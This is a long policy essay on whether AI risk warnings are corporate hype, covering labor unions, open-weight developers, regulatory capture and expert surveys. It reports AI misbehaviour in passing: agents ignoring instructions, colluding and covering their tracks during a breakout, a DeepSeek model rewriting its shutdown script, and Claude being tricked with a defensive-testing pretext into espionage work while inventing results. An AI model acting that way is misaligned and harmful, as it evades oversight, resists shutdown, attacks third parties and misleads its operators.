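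The bargaining argument is much weaker when critics extend it from jobs to alignment, although it is sensible to trust a source less after it has made self-serving predictions. An employer benefits when workers believe that software can do their jobs, but it is harder to see how the employer benefits when they learn that the software deceives its operators, since that is a reason to keep people in charge of it. Unions already argue for keeping people in charge on other grounds. The Teamsters want a human "safety operator" in robotaxis and autonomous trucks, and the AFL-CIO, the largest American labor federation, is asking state legislatures to stop AI from making health care decisions without human oversight, Bomey reports. An experiment in which a model ignored its instructions would support both campaigns, so a negotiator who dismissed it as hype would give up useful evidence.

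Some findings do fit the bargaining argument better. An employer who reads about an agent that hacked its way out of a test may remember only how capable the agent was. Unions object to job forecasts that treat the outcome as inevitable. Warnings that superintelligence is coming no matter what anyone does make the same claim on a larger scale, and a union can reject that claim without disputing the experiments.

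### Hollywood's answer to the extinction warnings

After Jacob Coxon's resignation in September 2026, The Verge asked film studios and entertainment unions what they thought of the warnings. SAG-AFTRA and the Writers Guild of America East responded, but Disney, Netflix, Amazon, Lionsgate and the other studios it approached did not. The Verge reported that entertainment labor groups were urging the public "to stay focused on what's already happening". The Labor Heritage Foundation's *What Hollywood Thinks About Existential AI Warnings* (2026) reproduces the report at length.

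Performers can point to specific cases. In September 2025 SAG-AFTRA condemned Tilly Norwood, an AI-generated character whose creator presented her as an actress. The union said such characters use "stolen performances to put actors out of work" (Bloomberg Law, *AI-Generated Actress Draws a Rebuke From Actors Union*, 2025). It later accused ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, of using members' voices and likenesses without permission in its video model Seedance 2.0 (TheWrap, *SAG-AFTRA Condemns ‘Unacceptable’ Seedance 2.0 AI Videos*). In June 2026 a letter from union members urging Congress to pass the NO FAKES Act, a bill against AI-generated deepfakes, drew 16,000 signatures (Fuster, *SAG-AFTRA's Anti-Deepfake Bill Endorsement Draws 16,000 Signatures*, 2026).

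Jobs are disappearing too, though the cause is less clear. Film and television production jobs in Los Angeles County fell by more than 35% between October 2022 and February 2026, according to Duke University. AI is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because some work has moved abroad. At the AFL-CIO's convention in June, SAG-AFTRA proposed a resolution for tax incentives to bring that work back (SAG-AFTRA, 2026).

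Like the distraction argument, this appeal doesn't settle whether the warnings are true. SAG-AFTRA's record suggests that it takes the larger danger fairly seriously. According to Understanding AI, the union endorsed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to guard against catastrophic harm, and also organized against a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. In a statement to a Senate forum on AI, its executive director, Duncan Crabtree-Ireland, called the technology "an existential threat to workers, and humans". He seems to have meant displacement more than extinction, because he went on to ask that AI remain a tool for human creativity and never replace it.

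The Verge's report gives another reason for the unions' emphasis. The AI that studios use to imitate actors or replace filmmaking tools differs from the systems that alarmed Coxon and Evan Hubinger, and does not seem dangerous in the same way. An actor whose face appears in an unauthorized video learns little about that problem from an experiment on whether a coding agent obeys instructions.

### The labor case for believing the warnings

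Some writers on the labor left think that reading alignment findings as hype leaves workers unprepared. In Jacobin's *AI Hype Is Real. So Is AI Risk* (2026), Leigh Phillips grants that suspicion is reasonable after the expensive excitement over cryptocurrency and the metaverse and a long series of failed doomsday predictions, from overpopulation to the Y2K bug. But Phillips points out that the wolf exists in the fable of the boy who cried wolf, and that the false alarms do harm because people stop responding to true ones.

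Phillips emphasizes that in the summer's breakout at OpenAI, the agents ignored explicit instructions to stay off the internet, worked together although they were supposed to be isolated from one another, and tried to cover their tracks. The essay proposes using labor power and state regulation as a "pincer movement" against the dangers, without dismissing whistleblowers as "tech bros" or treating manual workers who build data centers as class traitors.

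Randi Weingarten, president of the AFT, which represents teachers, health care workers and public employees, has gone further than most American union leaders. In September 2026 she said that warnings of rogue AI agents dominating or even extinguishing humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*. Her concern predates Coxon. After attending an earlier Senate forum, she described AI as a source of "serious concerns for democracy and humankind", according to an AFT press release.

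On December 1, Weingarten (2026) called in *We Must Keep Humans in Control* for an immediate pause on developing and deploying the most advanced ("frontier") AI systems where they pose "potentially catastrophic or existential risks". The pause would have no set end date and would last until "meaningful, enforceable and independently verified safeguards are in place". She also wants a ban on recursive self-improvement, which she defines as AI systems independently improving their own capabilities in ways that could escape human oversight. She says the proposal is compatible with using AI in schools and hospitals and with continuing to work with companies that accept binding safeguards.

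Her main reason is that AI is developing faster than anyone can understand, control or govern it. She blames commercial competition, which pushes companies to move quickly without the public's consent, and argues that no company should decide alone how much risk everyone else must accept. She thinks voluntary promises are inadequate and accuses the government of an "extraordinary abdication of responsibility" for dismissing warnings from people inside the companies and from independent scientists.

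Weingarten bases this case on testimony and doesn't discuss particular experiments. That is enough to justify asking for an investigation, but a pause needs a way to decide which systems it covers. Someone would have to test models for catastrophic risk and set a threshold, which companies would dispute. Engineers already use AI to write software, so a regulator enforcing the ban on self-improvement would also have to say how much of that help makes an improvement "independent". Weingarten answers doubts about enforcement with an example from her own union. Under the AFT's safety and privacy standard, AI companies that want a place in classrooms must make binding commitments on student data, safety and accountability, and outside bodies must certify them. The example shows what she means by verification, though checking how a company handles pupils' records is much easier than checking whether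 an unreleased model might escape control.

In the statement, Weingarten argues that the race toward dangerous systems also ignores ordinary workers' economic security, and that neither they nor their communities should pay for the change. On September 15, the AFT wrote to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, asking for an investigation of the debt behind the AI expansion. In her December statement, she calls the lack of regulation and the opaque financing of the "AI bubble" an "existential threat" to members' retirement security.

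The concern about a bubble is compatible with the case for a pause, because a company can borrow more than it will ever earn while building something dangerously powerful. Weingarten believes the warnings and thinks the companies may be overvalued, which counts against a common form of the hype reading, that anyone who believes the danger has accepted the sales pitch.

Her position has critics inside the union. The AFT's National Academy for AI Instruction trains teachers in partnership with Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic. In the MORE Caucus' *An Open Letter to AFT President Randi Weingarten*, two school-level leaders of New York City's teachers' union complained that the academy had started with little input from ordinary members, and asked it to teach more than unquestioning use of the tools. Weingarten wants to stop some of her partners' most valuable work, so even if the partnership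 led her to repeat the companies' warnings, as a suspicious reader might infer, it did not lead her to repeat their preferred remedies.

### Who builds the data centers

Unions disagree about AI partly because it takes work from some of their members and creates work for others. Data centers have provided jobs for many construction workers in a weak market. Without them, private nonresidential construction spending in June 2026 would have been nearly 8% lower than a year earlier, according to figures that Mills Rodrigo cites. Spending on data centers reached a record $6.5 billion in July. In Northern Virginia, Local 26 of the International Brotherhood of Electrical Workers has gained working hours and taken on hundreds of new apprentices.

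The companies have made formal agreements with unions based on this shared interest. North America's Building Trades Unions, a coalition of 14 construction unions, announced a training partnership with OpenAI in March and an agreement in April covering construction of a data center campus in Michigan for Oracle and OpenAI. Unions representing electricians and plumbers have also joined OpenAI and the investment firm Blackstone in an alliance against moratoriums on data center construction, Bomey reports.

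The unions on the other side have members who expect AI to replace them, weaken their position or lower the quality of their work. National Nurses United, the American Association of University Professors and the Association of Flight Attendants backed the bill that Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced in March to pause data center construction (Arria, 2026, *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI*). The dispute became public over the summer, when Don Slaiman, political coordinator of Local 26, defended data centers in the New York Times in August. Tyler Turner, president of a union of office workers, replied in the Guardian that labor should unite against them because of the technology they make possible.

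Arthur Wheaton, a labor scholar at Cornell University, told Bomey that many unions will support a technology that comes with training and doesn't replace jobs, but will reject one that replaces them. "One loses, the other might gain," he said. This makes it hard for the AFL-CIO to take a common position, because its 65 affiliated unions represent both builders and workers who fear for their jobs. Mills Rodrigo thinks this division explains why the federation's leaders have been reluctant to join the seven in ten Americans who oppose AI data centers in their area. Workers outside construction may also depend on the boom through their retirement savings.

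Unions agree more easily about who should write the rules. When two members of Congress proposed the Great American AI Act, a federal framework that would override state laws, Weingarten and the flight attendants' union president, Sara Nelson, called it "a giveaway to the AI industry". Their statement in AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act* echoed the AFL-CIO's. Unlike many open-source developers, these unions worry less about strict rules than about a weak federal law replacing stronger state laws.

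### Interest, trust or the warning itself

Material interest predicts a union's position on data centers well, but it predicts less well who accepted the extinction warnings. Actors and teachers both have reason to fear AI, yet the actors' union directed attention to existing harms while Weingarten took up the warnings. Her members' pensions give her a reason to keep quiet, because a halt to frontier development could cause the market fall she fears. Over the summer she also declined to support a national moratorium on data center construction, although she had appeared at the event where Sanders unveiled one. Her decision avoided a direct conflict with the building trades, but a pause on frontier AI would presumably also reduce demand for their work.

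Trust in the companies explains even less, since Weingarten says that Silicon Valley cannot police itself and most people who hold the hype reading would agree. But she finds an employee's warning more believable because the employee is criticizing the company's conduct. Someone who has accepted the bargaining argument may give the same warning less weight because it comes from the people selling the technology. Which inference is better depends on whether such warnings help or hurt the company.

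The content of the warning fits the pattern best, if that includes the proposed remedy. Weingarten pairs her warning with calls for binding rules, outside verification and human control, which the AFT was already demanding from companies that sell to schools. SAG-AFTRA supported a frontier safety bill that placed duties on developers, but had less use for a forecast of extinction with no evident bearing on its members' contracts. The kind of AI may also matter, since teachers work with general-purpose models from the companies issuing the warnings, while actors are fighting video generators.

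This explanation rests on a few public statements by union officers, and their members may think differently. The building trades would be a harder test, because accepting the danger would count against work they are fighting to keep. Self-interest would not easily explain why they accepted it, but if they rejected it, the reason could be either self-interest or honest doubt.

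## Open-source developers: safety claims as a case for closed models

Unlike the unions that opposed the Great American AI Act, many open-source developers fear strict rules more than weak ones. They have heard companies call models too dangerous to release since 2019, first with OpenAI's GPT-2 and later with Anthropic's Mythos. Each time, the danger was also a reason to keep the model closed.

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was for years Meta's chief AI scientist, has long been among the loudest opponents of strict AI rules. In 2023 he warned that regulating AI research in the name of safety could lead to regulatory capture. He called it "incredibly arrogant" of the leading companies to think that only they could develop AI safely, according to The Decoder's *Meta's AI chief says OpenAI's and Google Deepmind's AI optimism is overblown*. Other open-source advocates share his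 suspicion. In *On the importance of Open Source AI*, Belshaw (2026) introduces a transcript of a LeCun speech at the United Nations and writes that fears about AI are being exaggerated, probably so that regulation will destroy open-source alternatives.

### From a finding to a barrier

Regulatory capture can happen without anyone planning it. A company reports that its model did something alarming. Legislators, who cannot judge the experiment, respond with a rule that requires an audit, a license or a test before release. Complying costs about the same for a small developer as for a large one, because the auditor has to run the same tests and read the same kinds of documents for both. A large company can easily afford it, but a small one may sell itself, drop the project or never start, which leaves the company that raised the alarm with fewer rivals.

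Suppose an audit costs $2 million. A firm with $10 million in annual revenue would spend 20% of it on the audit, which could easily exceed its profit, while a firm with $10 billion would spend 0.02%. A volunteer project with no revenue could not pay. Delays would also be harder on small firms, since a startup with a year's cash would spend a quarter of it during a three-month wait for approval. David Sacks, who accused Anthropic of seeking regulatory capture, predicts "long queues as AI models wait for testing and approval" if the United States creates what he calls a "DMV for AI", after the state offices that license American drivers.

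A large company can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its competitors more. Its willingness to be regulated is therefore weak evidence of good faith, though it is not evidence of bad faith either. The economist Bruce Yandle observed that Baptists and bootleggers both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, the Baptists out of conviction and the bootleggers because the bans closed their legal competitors for a day. An AI company could have both motives for supporting regulation.

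LeCun argues that governments should focus on the outcomes of deploying AI systems. "Do not regulate research and development," he said in remarks that the CFA Institute (2026) published in January. His approach would spare developers the fixed cost, but harm can also occur before deployment, as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

### When a safety duty amounts to a ban

Open-weight developers would have a further problem even if compliance cost nothing. A company that hosts its own model can watch how people use it, close the accounts of those who misuse it, repair a fault or switch the model off. A developer who has published the weights can do none of this, because the copies run on other people's computers. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers "lose control" once they publish the weights.

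Some safety duties would therefore restrict open weights far more than others. An open-weight developer can test a model before release, if it has the money. But it cannot monitor every user, withdraw a faulty model or guarantee that nobody strips out the safeguards, so a law that required any of these things would in effect ban open release. This problem arose in California in 2024, when an early version of SB 1047 required developers to be able to shut a model down. After open-source developers protested, the bill's author, Scott Wiener, narrowed the duty to copies under the developer's control, but Governor Gavin Newsom still vetoed the bill.

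The same lack of control is the main safety argument against open weights, and a recent alignment finding supports it. In late November 2026 the Beijing-based safety organization Concordia AI reported that a DeepSeek model had tried to rewrite its own shutdown script during testing. It did so 40% of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12% of the time with filters active, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). People who download the weights get the model without those filters. The rates come from a staged test, as most such results do, but the capture argument gives little reason to discount them, because Concordia is an outside evaluator with no closed model to protect.

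### The cyber-espionage report of November 2025

The best-known clash over regulatory capture began on November 13, 2025, when Anthropic announced it had stopped a spying operation that used its models. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the operation to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The group targeted roughly 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

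The attackers had built a framework around Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. It divided each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate individually, and the operators told the model that it was doing defensive testing for a security firm. Claude then mapped networks, found weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tested stolen passwords and sorted the data it took. In one example, the model worked for one to four hours while its human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing the results and approving the next step. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80–90% of the tactical work. In its public summary, the company said that humans made perhaps four to six critical decisions per campaign.

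This report described misuse rather than an alignment finding in the strict sense, because people had directed the model to attack. The detail closest to an alignment finding is that Claude frequently overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for instance by claiming to have obtained credentials that did not work. The attackers therefore had to check its claims.

Democratic senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation. LeCun, then still at Meta, told Murphy he was being "played by people who want regulatory capture". LeCun wrote that Anthropic was using "dubious studies" to frighten people into having open-source models "regulated out of existence", The Stack reported. The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture* noted the resemblance to Sacks's accusation a month earlier.

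LeCun made one claim about the evidence and another about the motive, and the report does little to support the second. The attackers had used a closed model, and Anthropic asked for better safeguards and more sharing of threat information, without proposing a law or mentioning open-weight models. Murphy added the call for regulation. Still, LeCun's prediction that regulation would hurt open-weight developers was reasonable. Anthropic had ended the operation by noticing suspicious activity and banning the accounts behind it, and no open-weight developer could comply with a law that required the same response.

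Security practitioners also criticized the evidence in Anthropic's report, but they wanted something different from what LeCun wanted. When investigators describe an intrusion, they usually publish "indicators of compromise", such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or the digital fingerprints of their tools. Murray (2025) explains in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* that other organizations can search their own systems for these traces to find out whether the same group has attacked them. Anthropic's report contained no such indicators. A researcher who goes by djnn wrote that it "smells like bullshit" because readers could verify so little of it, and a consultant known as Kostas T scored it "90% Flex 10% Value". The Stack contrasted it with a report that the security firm Volexity had published a month earlier, which also described suspected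 Chinese hackers using language models but did include indicators.

Some of the distrust came from an episode in 2024, when Jason Clinton, then Anthropic's chief information security officer, claimed that its Opus model could find complex vulnerabilities in source code with trivial prompting. The security researcher Sean Heelan pointed out that in the published example the model appeared to have invented both the bug and the fix. Anthropic also made an error in its 2025 announcement, first stating that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. The next day it corrected this to thousands of requests, often several per second.

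Anthropic answered the practitioners. Jacob Klein, who leads its threat intelligence team, said in CyberScoop's *China's 'autonomous' AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* that the company had given the indicators to technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to publish them. He also played down the autonomy, saying that people had built the framework, which was the hardest part, and had reviewed Claude's output between steps: "That's why we said it's not fully automatic or fully agentic." He estimated that the same work would have taken a team of about ten people without Claude. The company had not replied to LeCun's charge of regulatory capture when IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* appeared.

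Klein's answer is adequate for the defenders who received the data. Everyone else still has to take the company's word, including for the 80–90% figure, which seems to leave out the work of building the framework. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US cybersecurity agency, gave Anthropic credit for disclosing the attacks but noted that outsiders still could not tell which tasks AI had accelerated and which ordinary tools could have done.

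On the programmers' forum Hacker News, KaiserPro, a former systems administrator at a large technology company, doubted that a language model would be much use for coordinating an attack. Another commenter asked whether the skeptics thought such an attack was impossible or only that Anthropic had embellished this one. It is now hard to argue that such attacks are impossible. The summer's breakouts involved real intrusions by AI agents, and OpenAI's reached a victim that could give its own account. In a September 2026 threat report, Anthropic (2026) described further campaigns against multiple victims, including one by a hacktivist using stolen access keys. Without the technical data, the public still cannot determine whether Anthropic embellished the 2025 case.

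### The open-weights letter of July 2026

The second dispute concerned open-weight models directly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model that came close to the best American systems. Reports followed that American officials were considering banning American companies from using Chinese open-weight models. On July 22 Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that companies with closed models stood to benefit from the scrutiny.

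Two days later 25 organizations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Hugging Face and the Linux Foundation, signed a letter asking Washington to avoid "premature restrictions" (full text in Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, 2026). They argued that open weights let startups and universities build on advanced models without paying frontier prices, create competition and free customers from dependence on a single supplier. They admitted that developers can't control weights once they are released and that modified versions are hard to trace, but maintained that openness may be one of the most important paths to safety because many more people can examine a model, find its weaknesses and develop safeguards.

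That last argument applies to alignment findings, since anyone with enough computing power can rerun a test on a model they have downloaded. However, James Landay of Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, who supports the letter's aim, points out in a quote published by the institute that users of open weights still cannot see what a model was trained on or why it behaves as it does. He calls this kind of release "open distribution".

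Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic's open-weights silence after its own Fable 5 ban* that OpenAI, Google and SpaceX had signed over the weekend, leaving Anthropic as the only leading laboratory that had not. Constantin also accused Anthropic of inconsistency, because it had made much the same case on its own behalf in June, when the government forced its Fable 5 model offline. PPC Land reported 77 signatories.

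On July 27 Anthropic published a statement by its chief executive, Dario Amodei. He wrote that the company "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. A ban on their use by American businesses would protect American AI companies from competition, he acknowledged, but would do nothing about hostile governments or criminals. He asked for three other things:

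- tighter controls on the sale of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China;
- action against "industrial-scale" distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a stronger one;
- mandatory testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, for cyber, biological and alignment risks before release.

Amodei wrote that he agreed with much of the letter, but he rejected its assumption that broad access helps defenders more than attackers. He gave biology as his counterexample. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while a defense against that virus would take years to produce and distribute. He wanted testing to settle such questions, and accepted that it might show that the risks of open models are manageable.

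### What Masnick and Iaso object to

Techdirt founder Mike Masnick states his objection in the headline of *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (2026), which continues, "It Just Wants To Ban Everything That Makes Them Good." He expects some open-weight model to become basic infrastructure for the next generation of software, as the Linux operating system did for the internet. American restrictions, he argues, would then guarantee that developers everywhere build on foreign models. He also finds it "rich" that a company that downloaded a library of pirated books should complain about others training on its models' outputs. (Anthropic settled a lawsuit over the books for $1.5 billion.) He doubts the claim that Moonshot distilled Kimi K3 from Fable 5. Fable 5 was new and had been offline for part of the time since its release, and people he consulted could not see how Moonshot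 had had enough time.

The suspicion of self-interest is best supported in the case of distillation. Amodei argues for acting against it because it brings China to within a few months of the American frontier, an argument based on national rivalry rather than alignment findings. Limits on distillation would also protect Anthropic's product from cheaper imitations. Yet the two sides are closer than Masnick's headline implies. The letter's signatories accept "targeted legal and commercial frameworks" against unlawful extraction, and Amodei quotes that proposal with approval. They disagree about how far the rules should reach. Advocates of open models told Axios that treating distillation as theft could restrict even independently developed models. A small developer under suspicion would have to show where its training data came from, which is expensive and sometimes impossible.

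In *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026), drafted in late July and published in September, the software developer and blogger Xe Iaso argues that mandatory safety testing is "functionally a ban", because officials would review models before anyone could release them and progress would move into big companies' labs. Iaso also complains that Amodei never explains what the testing would involve. Developers value open weights because they can run them on their own machines, under their own rules, with private data they would never send to another company. Iaso cites Hugging Face, which had a practical reason to want an open model after OpenAI's agents attacked it, in an incident that supplied some of the year's most alarming evidence about AI. The company needed a model that would discuss a security problem.

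Iaso is right that the proposal is vague. Amodei does not specify who would run the tests, how long they could take or what would count as failing. But a test becomes a ban only under certain conditions, for example if passing it requires safeguards that nobody can remove. Iaso also quotes Amodei's exemption for less capable models, "such as those from startups and academia", without considering which models it would cover. Iaso's own example, a small Qwen model that summarizes chat messages, would almost certainly fall below any threshold meant for frontier models.

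### Whom the rules cover

Amodei answers the capture argument by pointing to such exemptions. According to Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*, he wrote in August that Anthropic tries "very hard" to propose rules that slow the leading companies down and give smaller competitors an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain level of revenue or training spending.

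Current laws mostly support his claim. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heaviest duties, such as publishing a safety framework, apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, uses the same revenue figure, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028, but only for large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The European Union's AI Act exempts open-source models from some documentation duties unless they pose "systemic risk", which it presumes for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

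Under the American state laws, the $10 million firm in the example would not have to be audited. A firm with $500 million in revenue would spend only 0.4% of that revenue on a $2 million audit. The fixed-cost argument is therefore weak as a description of existing law. It is more persuasive as a forecast, because legislators can lower a threshold after the next alarm, and some proposals are stricter. In Massachusetts, Anthropic endorsed a version of a bill that required independent testing every six months and let the state sue companies that failed to comply. OpenAI endorsed a version without those provisions.

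Each kind of threshold also has its own weakness. A revenue limit exempts a well-funded startup with a powerful model but few sales. A limit on computing power misses capable models trained with little compute through distillation. A capability limit is somewhat circular, since someone has to test a model to learn whether it is capable enough to need testing, though a quick screening could exclude most small models. Thresholds also become outdated. Hedlin (2026) reports in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* that the UK's AI Security Institute estimated in July that the leading open-weight models were only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in hacking ability. If a regulator set the limit at the abilities of today's best closed models, open models would reach it within a year.

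Exemptions for small developers also fail to protect many of the people who make the capture argument. Most of them do not train large models but adapt ones that bigger companies have released, as Iaso does with one from Alibaba. If a rule leads the bigger company to keep its next model closed, even an exempt developer loses access to it. In ChinaTechNews' *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026), Harry Godfrey, whose Little Tech Association represents nearly 200 startups, said that an outright ban would be "an existential threat to hundreds of companies" that use open models. Testing would do less damage, since older and weaker models would stay available, but exempt developers could still lose access to newer ones. Amodei's reply does not address this version of the capture argument.

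Kahn defends regulation by comparing it to health rules for restaurants. Chains probably find these rules easier to follow than family businesses do, yet San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants, and the public is better off with the rules. The comparison shows that fixed costs don't always destroy competition. But it applies less well to a market that begins with only a few serious competitors, where losing two or three would matter far more.

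Federal policy in 2026 has hardly favored Anthropic. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) recounts how export controls took the company's Fable and Mythos models offline for nearly three weeks in June, after a dispute over a security vulnerability. In August, Hess (2026) wrote in *Open weight models excluded from US frontier model review* that the government's new voluntary safety review reportedly exempted open-weight models made by American companies. The exemption leaves the burden on closed models, so if Anthropic was trying to capture federal regulation, it had not succeeded.

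### The interests behind the letter

The signatories have interests too. Nvidia sells chips used to run open models, and every company that stops renting a closed model and hosts its own is a possible customer. Microsoft and Dell sell computing infrastructure. Mistral and Reflection develop open-weight models, Hugging Face distributes them, and Andreessen Horowitz and Y Combinator invest in startups that use them. OpenAI and Google, which earn their money from closed models, signed only after their absence had become news. LeCun left Meta at the end of 2025 and founded AMI Labs, which is also committed to open source and raised €1 billion this year, according to TechCentral.ie. He has argued the same way at both companies, which suggests conviction, but both stood to gain from the argument, and much the same is true of Amodei.

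If commercial interest were enough to discredit a safety claim, it would discredit both the letter's claim that openness makes AI safer and Anthropic's claim that it may not. Neither side's finances determine whether open weights help attackers more than defenders. Iaso objects to testing without having a comparable business at stake, so that objection does not depend on commercial interest. The law firm Mishcon de Reya finds Anthropic's cybersecurity concerns credible but thinks that restricting access may favor large AI companies. It recommends regulating capability and risk instead of openness as such.

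DeepSeek, which has built its reputation on open weights, has since adopted a policy along those lines. On December 3, 2026, it published conditions for releasing its future models, as TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reported. The company will approve hosted access and the release of weights separately, and will test every model it intends to open without the guardrails that protect its hosted service. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes three levels, which the company assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control:

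| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Condition for releasing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest existing open-weight model | The applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Further risk analysis, strict mitigation and approval by an internal ethics committee |
| L3 | At or above the leading closed models | Committee approval and a documented margin of safety |

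The levels move as other developers release stronger models, so a model less capable than the best one already available to download will always face the lightest requirements. This spares most small projects and avoids a fixed limit that open models would soon exceed. But it also lets the accepted danger rise with every release by a competitor, which someone worried about catastrophe would reject. DeepSeek will judge its own models, with a committee drawn mainly from its own staff.

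The policy still weakens the claim that testing before release is a disguised ban, because a company that profits from openness chose to do it. It does not disprove the claim, since a company that writes its own test can also decide how hard it is to pass. Open-source developers will learn more when DeepSeek has a model at the highest level and must decide whether to publish the weights.

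## Whether the warnings are sincere and whether they pay

Critics who call the warnings hype assume that a warning benefits the company behind it. Defenders of the warnings answer that the speakers are sincere and that no sensible company would advertise this way. A sincere warning can still be profitable, though, and the evidence on sincerity is much better than the evidence on profit.

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls every version of the corporate-plot theory "clearly false". He argues that experts with no tie to the big companies are just as worried as the companies' staff, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such a plot would be "incredibly dumb". Alexander has a stake in the argument because he helped write *AI 2027*, a forecast of how superintelligence might arrive, with Daniel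 Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who is one of his examples.

### What independent experts believe

Alexander's main evidence is a 2024 AI Impacts survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics, who had presented papers at large AI conferences. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity or permanently strip it of power, and 72% thought safety research should have a higher priority.

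*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on 2,778 researchers surveyed in 2023. Different respondents saw different wordings, and depending on the wording, 38% to 51% gave at least a 10% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. AI Impacts has asked nearly the same questions since 2016 (AI Impacts, *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, 2023), so the results can be compared with earlier ones. As in the 2022 survey, the typical answer was 5% for extinction in general but 10% for extinction through loss of control. An event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so these numbers are better read as a level of worry than as a calculation. Most of the researchers also thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones.

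Only about 15% of the researchers invited to AI Impacts' 2023 survey took part. If those who see at least a 10% chance of extinction were twice as likely to reply as everyone else, a true share of 35% would show up in the results as 52%. In its *FAQ* on its methods, AI Impacts says that misunderstandings have led people to underestimate how robust the survey is. The survey asks about the pace of AI progress as well as the dangers, so it probably attracts more than just worried researchers. But nobody knows what the other 85% think, and AI Impacts grew out of the AI safety community.

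Even 35% would be far too many for the worry to be something that companies made up, so the survey supports Alexander's most important point. The totals he cites don't establish his stronger claim, that outsiders are just as concerned as company staff, because they aren't broken down by employer. Academics also learn much of what they know about the newest models from the companies' own papers, so those who are financially independent may still rely on the companies for information. Opinion has not softened since the survey. In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a newer survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development.

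Alexander also cites the three scientists who shared the 2018 Turing Award for their work on deep learning. Two of them, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, now warn the public about AI. Alexander writes that neither had ties to a major AI company, but Hinton worked at Google until 2023, when he resigned to speak freely. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company and is not worried. The only one of the three with a product to sell therefore gives no warning, though three people prove little.

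### Early belief and forgone money

Dario Amodei's record on AI risk predates Anthropic. In October 2013, when he had no job in technology, he debated strategy with Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known early writer on the dangers of superintelligence. The published conversation runs to 62 pages. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he feared an arms race in which safety would decline, and that he hoped AI developers could cooperate. That year he hired an ethics adviser, Page Hedley, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that laboratories form a coalition and eventually coordinate with an international body. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

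This is strong evidence against deliberate deception, at least for Amodei, because he had nothing to sell in 2013 and his proposals have changed little since 2017. But it doesn't explain why a company stresses a particular danger at a particular time, since executives hold many sincere beliefs and choose which to publicize. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026, Amodei described the dangers at length, told readers to "avoid doomerism" and asked only for limited rules. Eight months later he wanted the whole industry to slow down. He had written in January that tougher measures would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger", and the summer's breakouts arguably provided it. But he also published the new demand four days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, when his company was under great pressure to respond.

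Hiring makes employees' sincerity less informative than it looks. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that most of Anthropic's early staff came from the AI safety community, because the founders had left OpenAI over safety and attracted people who agreed with them. If a hundred such employees say they are frightened, that amounts to fewer than a hundred independent opinions, since many of them got the job partly because they were already frightened. Investors may have selected the founders in a similar way, since people who think AI could end civilization also tend to think it will be immensely powerful, and investors want to back people who think that. The same companies could therefore produce both sincere alarm and good publicity without anyone planning it.

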